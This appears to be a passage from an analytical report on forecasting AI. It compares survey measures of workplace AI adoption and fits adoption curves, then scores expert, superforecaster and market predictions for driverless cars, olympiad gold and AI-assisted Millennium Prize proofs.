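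A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta produced a much higher figure for November 2025, with 78 percent of the workforce at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the different mix of firm sizes explains much of the gap. Firms answering the Census Bureau may also count only substantial use, while senior executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53 percent of employees surveyed by Gallup in the third quarter of 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily. The first figure includes people who asked a chatbot for help with only three emails all year. The economist Alexander Bick and colleagues estimate the share of all work hours in which people use generative AI. That share is far lower, because most users need AI for only a small part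 of their week.

| Measure | Most recent estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 25% | Late 2026 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | Around December 2025 |
| Workforce at firms that have adopted AI (Atlanta Fed) | 78% | November 2025 |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Employees who use AI daily (Gallup) | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
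| Work hours with generative AI (Bick and colleagues) | 1.6–6.6% | November 2024 |

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function. The last figure under the old wording was 10 percent (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*), and by the end of the year the figure under the new wording was 18 percent. The bureau had also suspended the survey from 6 October to 16 November (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*). The two series don't overlap, so nobody can separate real growth exactly from the effect of the wording. But the share had risen by only four points in the previous year, so most of the eight-point jump must come from the new question. The share rose by about half in professional services and more than doubled in manufacturing, so no single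 factor converts old figures into new ones.

Short series can also mislead even when the survey wording stays the same. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* concluded in late 2025 that adoption seemed to be slowing, partly because daily use of generative AI at work had risen only from 12.1 to 12.6 percent between August 2024 and August 2025. Allen, using the same survey, reports a rise from about 9 to 12 percent between November 2024 and November 2025. The first comparison implies growth of 4 percent in a year and the second 32 percent, though the populations behind them may differ slightly. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the old Census series and found that growth had sped up in August 2024, from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year. Poleg estimated the turning point from the data and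 calls it exploratory.

The adoption shares do not measure how much a firm does with AI. Yu and colleagues had a language model grade the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500 share index, and by that measure only 11 percent had deeply integrated AI into their business in 2025. Use can also grow quickly among organisations that have already adopted AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June, output grew fourfold, which a count of adopters would miss.

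### Two percent or four percent of work hours

In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that generative AI would assist 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. The questionnaire gave the current share as 2 percent, based on an early version of Bick's paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1 percent, as the baseline. The forecast implies a ninefold increase from the original baseline but about a 4.4-fold increase from the new one.

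| Share in November 2024 | Increase needed to reach 18% | Growth per year over six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 11-fold | 50% |
| 2% | 9-fold | 44% |
| 4.1% | 4.4-fold | 28% |
| 6.6% | 2.7-fold | 18% |

With the better baseline, the experts' answers would have depended on how they made their forecasts. Those who estimated the 2030 share directly would still say 18 percent. Those who expected a gain of 16 points would say 20 percent, and those who expected ninefold growth would say 37 percent. The public's median forecast of 10 percent is five times the questionnaire's baseline but less than 2.5 times the revised one.

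This uncertainty will also affect how the forecasts are resolved. If estimates for 2030 have the same relative spread as those for 2024, a midpoint of 18 percent would have a range of about 7 to 29 percent. The median expert gave a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent, so even that cautious forecast could be judged right or wrong depending on the estimation method.

The share of hours is the product of two other shares,

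$$H = a \times h,$$

where *a* is the share of workers who use generative AI and *h* the share of their hours in which they use it. In November 2024 about 31 percent of the workforce used it at work, so a value of 4.1 percent for *H* makes *h* about 13 percent. If 70 percent of workers use it in 2030, *h* must reach 26 percent for the forecast to come true. Both shares would have to roughly double, and most surveys track only the first.

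### Adoption curves and what drives them

Adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. The *logistic* model assumes that people adopt faster when more others have already done so, and more slowly as fewer remain:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1-\frac{A}{L}\right), \qquad A(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

Here *A* is the share that has adopted, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the growth rate, and *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Moving from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.4/*k* years.

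The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a more general model in 1969. If *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p+qF)(1-F),$$

where *p* represents influences such as advertising, which work even if nobody else has adopted, and *q* represents imitation. If *p* is zero, this becomes the logistic model with *k* = *q*. Adoption is fastest ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years after launch, which is 6.2 years for *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. Halving *p* delays that peak by two years.

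Neither equation contains a price or a profit, but a modeller can make the parameters depend on them. Suppose a firm adopts AI only if the yearly gain per worker exceeds the yearly cost:

$$g\,w > c + \frac{m}{T},$$

where *g* is the productivity gain, *w* the worker's pay, *c* the price of the AI, and *m* the complementary investment, such as training and reorganisation, spread over *T* years. The ceiling *L* is then the share of firms that meet this condition.

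If a worker costs $60,000 a year and AI brings a gain of 2 percent, the gain is worth $1,200 a year. If reorganising costs $5,000 per worker over four years, or $1,250 a year, the firm wouldn't adopt AI even if it were free. If reorganising costs half as much and AI costs $400 a year, the total is $1,025 and adoption is profitable. Cheaper AI can therefore do little for adoption while reorganising is expensive, though a more capable system may raise the gain enough to justify the expense.

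Yu and colleagues add that adoption can be slow because profits can fall at first, as a firm pays for reorganisation before it benefits. A firm may also prefer to wait until others have discovered the risks. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) adds a firm's readiness to a logistic curve, so that better data and management make the curve steeper and start it earlier. Such models are more realistic than a plain logistic curve, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same few years of data.

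### The same points, different ceilings

Even the plain curve is hard to estimate early. Gallup's figure for employees who use AI at least a few times a year was 21 percent in 2023, according to eWeek's *Daily AI Use at Work Has Doubled* (2025). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports 40 percent for the second quarter of 2025 and 45 percent for the third. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* gives 50 percent for early 2026, up from 46 percent the quarter before, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) gives 52 percent for the second quarter. The latest figure is 53 percent. The table shows the best logistic fit to these seven figures for each of four assumed ceilings.

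| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate *k* | Typical error of the fit | Forecast for late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.79 | 1.3 points | 60% |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.9 points | 69% |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.8 points | 76% |
| 100% | 0.45 | 1.0 points | 89% |

The ceiling of 60 percent fits slightly worse than the others, but ceilings of 70 and 100 percent fit almost equally well. All four curves have an R-squared (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of at least 0.98, yet their forecasts for 2030 differ by up to 29 percentage points. Until growth has clearly slowed, forecasters have to base the ceiling on something other than the fit, such as a judgment about how many jobs AI could help with.

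In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) fit an S-curve to nine annual adoption figures, for 2017 to 2025, from the consultancy McKinsey's survey of companies. The growth rate is 0.25, which means adoption takes about 18 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. The R-squared is only 0.70, which is poor for a curve with three adjustable parameters and nine points. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve. A second fit, to the share of job advertisements that mention AI, has a growth rate of 0.13 and an R-squared of 0.39.

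Their model of job displacement nevertheless uses a growth rate of 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, which shortens the 18 years to about five. They argue that AI agents will spread faster than older kinds of AI, and their upper bound of 2.1 comes from another consultancy's forecast. The share of the occupations they studied that pass their threshold for moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2027 rises from 2.5 percent with a rate of 0.40 to 87 percent with a rate of 1.20. Even 0.40 is above both fitted rates, although the paper describes this range as bracketing the gap between the assumed and fitted rates.

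LEAP's forecast for work hours is close to the slower of these curves. With a ceiling of 100 percent, growth from 4.1 to 18 percent in six years implies a rate of 0.27, close to the McKinsey fit's 0.25. The share would reach 16 percent at the McKinsey rate and 39 percent at 0.45, the rate in the Gallup fit with the same ceiling.

Neither rate measures growth in hours, so the comparison can't show that the experts are too cautious. The number of occasional users could level off while each user's hours keep rising. But anyone who uses a curve to forecast 18 percent should say which series the growth rate came from, because that choice can more than double the forecast.

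### Capable AI and an ordinary economy

In a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to the economy if AI became much more capable. They used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 much like LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

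The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The average economist gave moderate AI progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress a 14 percent chance. AI specialists gave the two a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists.

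Yet most respondents expected fairly ordinary economic growth. Their median forecast was 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2 percent in typical official and private forecasts. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, far below the rates that GATE produces. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline.

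Economists explained the small effect on growth by pointing to the slow payoff from earlier technologies, such as electricity, and to shortages of power and chips. In an adoption curve, such obstacles would mean a lower growth rate or a slowly rising ceiling.

The study also tested why forecasts differ. A simplified version with two scenarios shows the logic. If someone gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects growth of *r* in that case and *o* otherwise, then his or her overall expected growth is

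$$G = p\,r + (1-p)\,o.$$

Suppose economic growth would be 3.5 percent with rapid AI progress and 2.3 percent without it. Two people who put the probability of rapid progress at 5 and 30 percent disagree strongly about AI's progress, but their growth forecasts differ by only 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose both put the probability at 14 percent, but one expects growth of 1 percent with rapid progress and the other expects 7 percent. Their forecasts differ by 0.8 points. Economists' 80 percent range for growth with rapid progress was also 1 to 7 percent.

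Karger and colleagues split the variance of the real answers in a similar way. Experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they held different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. Answers also varied much less between professions than within them. Better forecasts of benchmarks would therefore resolve only a minor part of the disagreement about growth.

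The split may understate how much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI progress, because the scenarios stop at 2030 while many of the economic forecasts are for 2050. Two people could agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about AI's effects. The forecasts for 2030 will be the first that anyone can check, but an ordinary recession could move growth by more than the half point that separates these respondents from the usual forecasts.

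### Driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars have a longer record, and much of it is poor. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, autonomous cars provided only 0.27 percent of US ride-hailing trips, according to the baseline that LEAP's organisers gave their panel. Zimmer and Musk had a commercial interest in optimism, so their errors are weak evidence of how independent forecasters would have done.

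LEAP's median expert forecast that the share would be 7.3 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, assumed the share would double every year.

| | 2027 | 2030 | Yearly growth to 2027 | Yearly growth from 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
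| LEAP experts | 7.3% | 20% | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The two forecasts are nearly the same for 2030 but differ by more than a factor of three for 2027, so 2027 is the better test. A logistic curve through the baseline and the experts' two medians would level off at about 21 percent of the market, and few experts can have expected autonomous cars to stop spreading there. The curve probably levels off so low because each median summarises a separate set of answers.

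Mayland expected slower growth because companies must build many more cars and deal with new rules in each city. He thought he might be wrong if Musk turned many existing Teslas into robotaxis at once, or if an accident led to stricter regulation. A single year without growth would halve his forecast for 2030.

Early growth was closer to the experts' path. Waymo, the company behind the 0.27 percent baseline, announced in October 2024 that it was providing more than 150,000 paid trips a week. According to a leaked letter from an investor, it was providing 450,000 in December 2025, nearly threefold growth a year. If total ride-hailing trips stayed the same, Waymo's share was then about 0.8 percent, and two more years of threefold growth would bring it to the experts' figure for 2027. But these numbers cover one company and only the first of the three years, and growth that fast becomes harder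 to sustain as the fleet gets larger.

### Firms' own plans

Firms' own forecasts of deployment have the best record so far. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In late April 2026, 23.0 percent expected to use AI by the autumn, and the latest share using it is 25 percent.

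| Target date | Firms' plans | No change | Recent trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, old wording | About 9% | 6% | 7.5% | About 9% |
| October 2026, new wording | 23.0% | 19.8% | 22.3% | About 25% |

The two simple forecasts for June 2025 start from October 2024, when 6 percent of firms used AI. The trend forecast uses the growth over the year before that. For October 2026, it uses the growth since December 2025. The plans were more accurate than both simple forecasts each time, but only slightly more accurate than the trend forecast in 2026.

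Two other sets of plans are harder to check. Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied that 22 percent of them would be using AI by mid-2026. The share stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If it then rose steadily to 25 percent, it was about 21 percent in mid-June, close to what firms had planned. In October 2025, 14 percent of firms expected to use AI in producing goods or services by the spring, but the bureau stopped asking that question before anyone could compare the plans with the outcome.

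Firms have an advantage over other forecasters because they know their own budgets and projects, and many can carry out their plans without waiting for a technical breakthrough. That advantage should shrink quickly the further ahead they forecast, since few small firms know what software they will use in 2030. About one in ten also say they don't know whether they use AI now.

The evidence is thin, with only two clear outcomes from one survey in one country, both forecast six months ahead. LEAP's experts, GATE and the prediction markets described earlier did not forecast this share for these dates, so firms' plans have beaten only the simple rules. The next test comes in spring 2027, when 28.2 percent of firms expect to be using AI, according to a summary of the Goldman Sachs report by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News.

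## How forecasts changed as two mathematics milestones approached

Firms can forecast their own use of AI six months ahead because they know their budgets. Nobody had information that good about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad or solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a reward of $1 million each. AI reached the first milestone in July 2025 and the second in September 2026. People had published forecasts of both for years, so we can check how much the forecasts improved as the milestones approached.

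### Why later forecasts tend to be better

Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that superforecasters did as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The questions in the tournament that produced the superforecasters were mostly about world politics. Le found that Kalshi prices were almost perfectly calibrated in a contract's last hour but too close to 50 percent more than a month earlier. The evidence on AI is thinner, and Prieto's regression on the Metaculus tournament was too imprecise to show whether lead time mattered.

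Forecasts improve mainly because of news. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability *p* today and will give it *P* next month. A forecaster who could predict the direction of the change should make it now, so the average value of *P* must be *p*. The expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) today. Next month it will be

$$\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] = p(1-p) - \mathrm{Var}(P),$$

so the expected gain in accuracy equals the variance of the revision. Take a forecast of 20 percent that has a one-in-five chance of rising to 60 percent and will otherwise fall to 10. Its expected score improves from 0.16 to 0.12. A forecast that hardly moves can hardly improve.

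Forecasts also fall when time passes without the event. An event with a steady 2 percent chance of happening each month has a 38 percent chance of happening within two years. After one year without it, the chance for the remaining year is 22 percent, even though there has been no bad news.

Third, an aggregated forecast can move because the group of forecasters changes. If several sceptics join a small group, the median drops even though nobody has changed their mind.

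### Gold at the olympiad

Olympiad contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Roughly the top twelfth win gold. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level under the same time limits, without tools or internet access (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced a similar result. Each company's model solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold.

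The best-known forecasts come from a November 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that, in some year up to 2025, an AI built before that year's olympiad would be able to win gold at it. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. The later figures in the table come from the 2022 tournament (XPT) and from Manifold.

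| Forecast made | Lead time | Forecaster | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 44 months | Christiano | 8% | −2.53 |
| November 2021 | 44 months | Yudkowsky | At least 16% | −1.83 or better |
| June–October 2022 | 33–37 months | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | −3.77 |
| June–October 2022 | 33–37 months | XPT experts | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| July 2024 | 12 months | Manifold, on the bet | At least 30% | −1.20 or better |
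| By 1 July 2025 | 18 days or more | Manifold, 2025 olympiad only | 63% | −0.46 |
| 12 July 2025 | 7 days | Manifold, on the bet | 45% | −0.80 |

The scores improve overall, but not steadily. The superforecasters of 2022, whose figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, had more recent information than Christiano but gave gold less than a third of his probability. This difference comes from who was forecasting and is not evidence about the effect of lead time. Although Christiano was the sceptic in the argument, he was about as accurate as the tournament's experts.

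His own forecast had changed a lot within one week in 2021, without any news about AI. He first said that gold was significantly more than five years away, then raised his estimate of the chance of gold after looking up old problems and medal cut-offs. In a later comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called this a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for AI. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which fits a forecast of 8 percent well.

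The result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of about two (16 divided by 8). If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by a factor of only 1.1 (92 divided by 84). Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. Every model failed on problem 6 in 2025, so that forecast did well. A year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42.

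### A jump in 2024, then a year of doubt

The biggest recorded change came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. According to notes on Manifold's price chart, the price rose 20 points after a retracted article leaked the result and 30 points after the official announcement. Unless the price fell in between, it must have reached at least 50 percent. A year later, a week before the milestone, the price was 45 percent.

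The traders had reasons for doubt, so this was not necessarily a failure to learn. Only one olympiad remained before the bet expired. Four full solutions are worth 28 points, which Christiano estimated would be enough for gold in only 10 to 20 percent of years. His rules for conceding the bet also required the AI to be complete before the contest and to work within the contestants' time limits, and they gave no credit for partial solutions.

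Metaculus users were similarly cautious, though their main question was about an open-source AI, one that anyone can download. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, with a 25 percent chance by March 2025. Interpolating between these dates gives about 31 percent by July 2025, and their forecast for any AI should have been at least that high. On 4 July 2025, they expected gold from a publicly available language model in January 2026 and from an open-source one in June 2026, according to the page for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). After the olympiad, their estimate for open-source gold moved two months later, to August 2026. The models that had just won were not open-source, and another olympiad had passed.

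Small differences in the rules changed prices a lot in the final weeks. A comment on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 63 percent by 1 July. On 9 July, nine traders in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* gave a 12 percent chance to a model that was already public. Accrue's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?* listed a real-money contract, with about $1 million in trading, that named two outside competitions as its sources. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open-source before the olympiad began, so the contract's price was not the chance of a gold-medal score.

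The result also depended on luck in how hard the problems were. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If two problems had been like the sixth, the same models would have missed gold. Even a trader who knew exactly how good the models were could not have been certain of the result, so a price of 45 or 63 percent was not obviously bad.

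### Could METR's trend have predicted it?

*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that METR's time horizons could have been used to predict that an LLM would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o3 had a METR time horizon of 20 minutes at 80 percent success. The post adds nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six for the usual delay before companies release a model. It assumes that the horizon doubles every three months, faster than METR's general trend, because answers in mathematics are easy to check. Three doublings give a horizon of 160 minutes, which is longer than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem.

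The conclusion depends on choices made after the result was known. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast is 95 minutes, barely above what is needed. With METR's old doubling time of seven months, it is 49 minutes. If the company had no unreleased progress to draw on, even the three-month doubling time gives only 40 minutes. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of six only 66 percent of the time, assuming the problems are independent.

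Still, the calculation used figures available before the olympiad, and someone who ran it with several doubling times could reasonably have arrived at even odds, about the same as Manifold's. The trend gave no earlier warning than the silver medal did. Before the olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* pointed to more direct evidence: the four problems DeepMind solved in 2024, and the two out of six that the best general language models could solve on a similar US contest in 2025.

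### The first Millennium Prize problems solved by AI

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a second in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

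The LEAP panel had made its forecasts for this milestone a year earlier, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50 percent or more and another quarter at 10 percent or less.

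LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though the milestone arrived within about a year, which makes the experts' forecasts look far too low. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires general acceptance by mathematicians and won't consider a solution until two years after its publication in a qualifying outlet, so a solution from September 2026 can't meet the two-year rule before September 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the gap between publication and award was more than seven years.

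The superforecaster Dan Mayland had noticed this rule. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The table shows scores for his forecasts and the median expert's in both cases.

| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland | Log scores if "yes" (expert, Mayland) | Log scores if "no" (expert, Mayland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
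| 2027 | 10% | 2% | −2.30, −3.91 | −0.11, −0.02 |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | −1.61, −0.92 | −0.22, −0.51 |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | −0.51, −0.22 | −0.92, −1.61 |

Mayland's 2 percent will almost certainly be the best forecast in the table under the actual rule, though it would be the worst if the date of the proof counted. He found the rule "super satisfying" because it let him make a confident forecast without knowing much about AI's mathematical ability. That also makes a good score on this question poor evidence of foresight about AI.

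The 2030 outcome is still open. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If that proof is correct, the AI's contribution might not meet LEAP's condition, because people could have proved the hypothesis without it.

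The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. LEAP allows this because it accepts substantial help, but several other forecasting questions require the AI to do all the mathematics.

### Forecasts that got worse

Metaculus and Manifold have more than a year of forecasts on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem before 2030. These are the recorded probabilities, with the log score each would get if the Navier–Stokes proof counted.

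| Recorded | Lead time | Source | Forecasters or traders | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 20 months | Metaculus | 14 | 39.3% | −0.93 |
| July 2025 | 14 months | Metaculus | 16 | 27.8% | −1.28 |
| July 2025 | 14 months | Manifold, yes-or-no market | 173 | 31% | −1.17 |
| July 2025 | 14 months | Manifold, first market on the year | 53 | 31% | −1.17 |
| July 2025 | 14 months | Manifold, second market on the year | 46 | 55% | −0.60 |
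| August 2025 | 13 months | Metaculus | 18 | 26.8% | −1.32 |

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The forecast chance of this happening by 2030 fell 12.5 points between January and August 2025, from 39.3 to 26.8 percent, a period that included the olympiad gold. If the chance was spread evenly over the five years to 2030, seven months without a solution would have lowered it only to 35.7 percent. The other nine points came from forecasters changing their minds or from newcomers, who can move the result a lot in such a small group. In August, the median forecast date was August 2035, almost two years later than in January.

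Manifold's two markets on the year had nearly the same question but differed by 24 points at the same time. The probability for 2025–2029 was 31 percent in *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 55 percent in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only by two capital letters. A trader could have bet on 2025–2029 in the first market and against it in the second, but few people were trading in either. The second market's later ranges were much wider (2030 to 2049, for instance), which may have drawn attention to its 2025–2029 range.

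A larger group's forecast hardly changed. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question, doesn't depend on a date, so passing time shouldn't affect the forecast. The forecast was 40 percent from 223 people in December 2024 and 38 percent from 230 people in November 2025. In between, AI had gone from silver to gold at the olympiad. Either the forecasters thought that results on contest problems weren't evidence of research ability, or most of them never came back to update.

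Metaculus users also contradicted one another. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new forecasts by January 2025, with 182 people giving a 58 percent chance. In November 2025, a smaller group's median date for the next solution was September 2031, with only a 25 percent chance of one before October 2028. If a proof is enough to settle the first question, the older forecast was much better.

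For the Riemann hypothesis itself, forecasts a year ahead were far off. In November 2025 the median date on Metaculus, from 21 people, was December 2059. In October 2025 Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put "no proof" at 86 percent and a proof by AI, alone or with people, at 11 percent. In December 2025 traders on Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 5 percent. That forecast will probably score well, because Anthropic proved the hypothesis first.

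### What real money said in 2026

A real-money contract pays if the Clay Institute *awards* another Millennium Prize by a given date. The April prices come from Octagon AI, and Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the June prices.

| Award before | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | – | 13% |
| 2029 | 17% | 33% |
| 2030 | 33% | 38% |
| 2035 | 57% | 58% |

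An award before 2029 requires a solution published by the end of 2026. The price for 2029 nearly doubled in two months, while the price for 2035 barely moved, so traders seem to have expected the same event sooner. This is the only clear sign in these records of a market moving in the right direction before OpenAI's announcement.

I would be more impressed by it if the 2028 price made sense.

An award before 2028 required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and nobody is known to have done so. If traders can earn 4 percent elsewhere, having their money tied up can explain a price of about 6 cents on an event that can't happen within 18 months, but not a price of 13 cents. Some traders had apparently not read the institute's rules, and their bets on 2029 may have had little to do with what they expected to happen in 2026.

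The contract's rules could also exclude OpenAI's proof. They require a positive proof and exclude counterexamples unless otherwise specified. OpenAI proved that smooth flow can break down. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists this result among the alternatives in the official problem, but a strict reader could call it a counterexample. Alpöge's proof would not have this problem.

### Eleven days' notice

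OpenAI started around 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes on 28 August and had a solution within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The announcement came 11 days after the start. Outsiders had almost no time to learn of the attempt, so a public forecast could jump only after the announcement.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with slightly more warning. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full one, but the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). After the October result, it would have been sensible to move the forecast date from 2059 to the next few years, but that would still have been too late.

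The best early signal came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem, and his latest date was only about two months too early, though a competitor published first. LEAP panellists with high forecasts often cited him. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss such statements, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Mayland called Hassabis's credibility the biggest factor in his own forecast. Many confident predictions by company leaders have failed, so trusting all of them would not have been a good rule.

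Benchmark results were used to support both optimistic and sceptical forecasts. Optimists on the panel cited the olympiad and FrontierMath, while sceptics replied that AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of FrontierMath's hardest problems. By the summer of 2026 there was a better indicator. *Hurtling through 2026* describes how AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions within a couple of months. That was a real warning, but it came only weeks before the milestone.

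None of the causal economic models discussed earlier gave a date for either milestone. Their equations deal with effective compute and the automation of work, and nobody had estimated how much computation it would take to solve a Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes effort used up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. A model of how much computation companies can devote to *running* AI might have shown that they had enough for such an attempt, but it could not have shown that the attempt would succeed or that OpenAI would choose this problem.

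### Two milestones picked in hindsight

This comparison includes both milestones because AI reached them, and choosing them this way makes every sceptical forecast look bad. If the superforecasters of 2022 gave each of 43 different events a 2.3 percent chance and were perfectly calibrated, about one of those events would still happen.

Forecasts of things that didn't happen get much less attention than forecasts of things that did. In January 2025, 75 users answering Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* put the chance of this happening before July 2025 at 0.8 percent, and it didn't happen. People who made optimistic forecasts about driverless cars were wrong for years.

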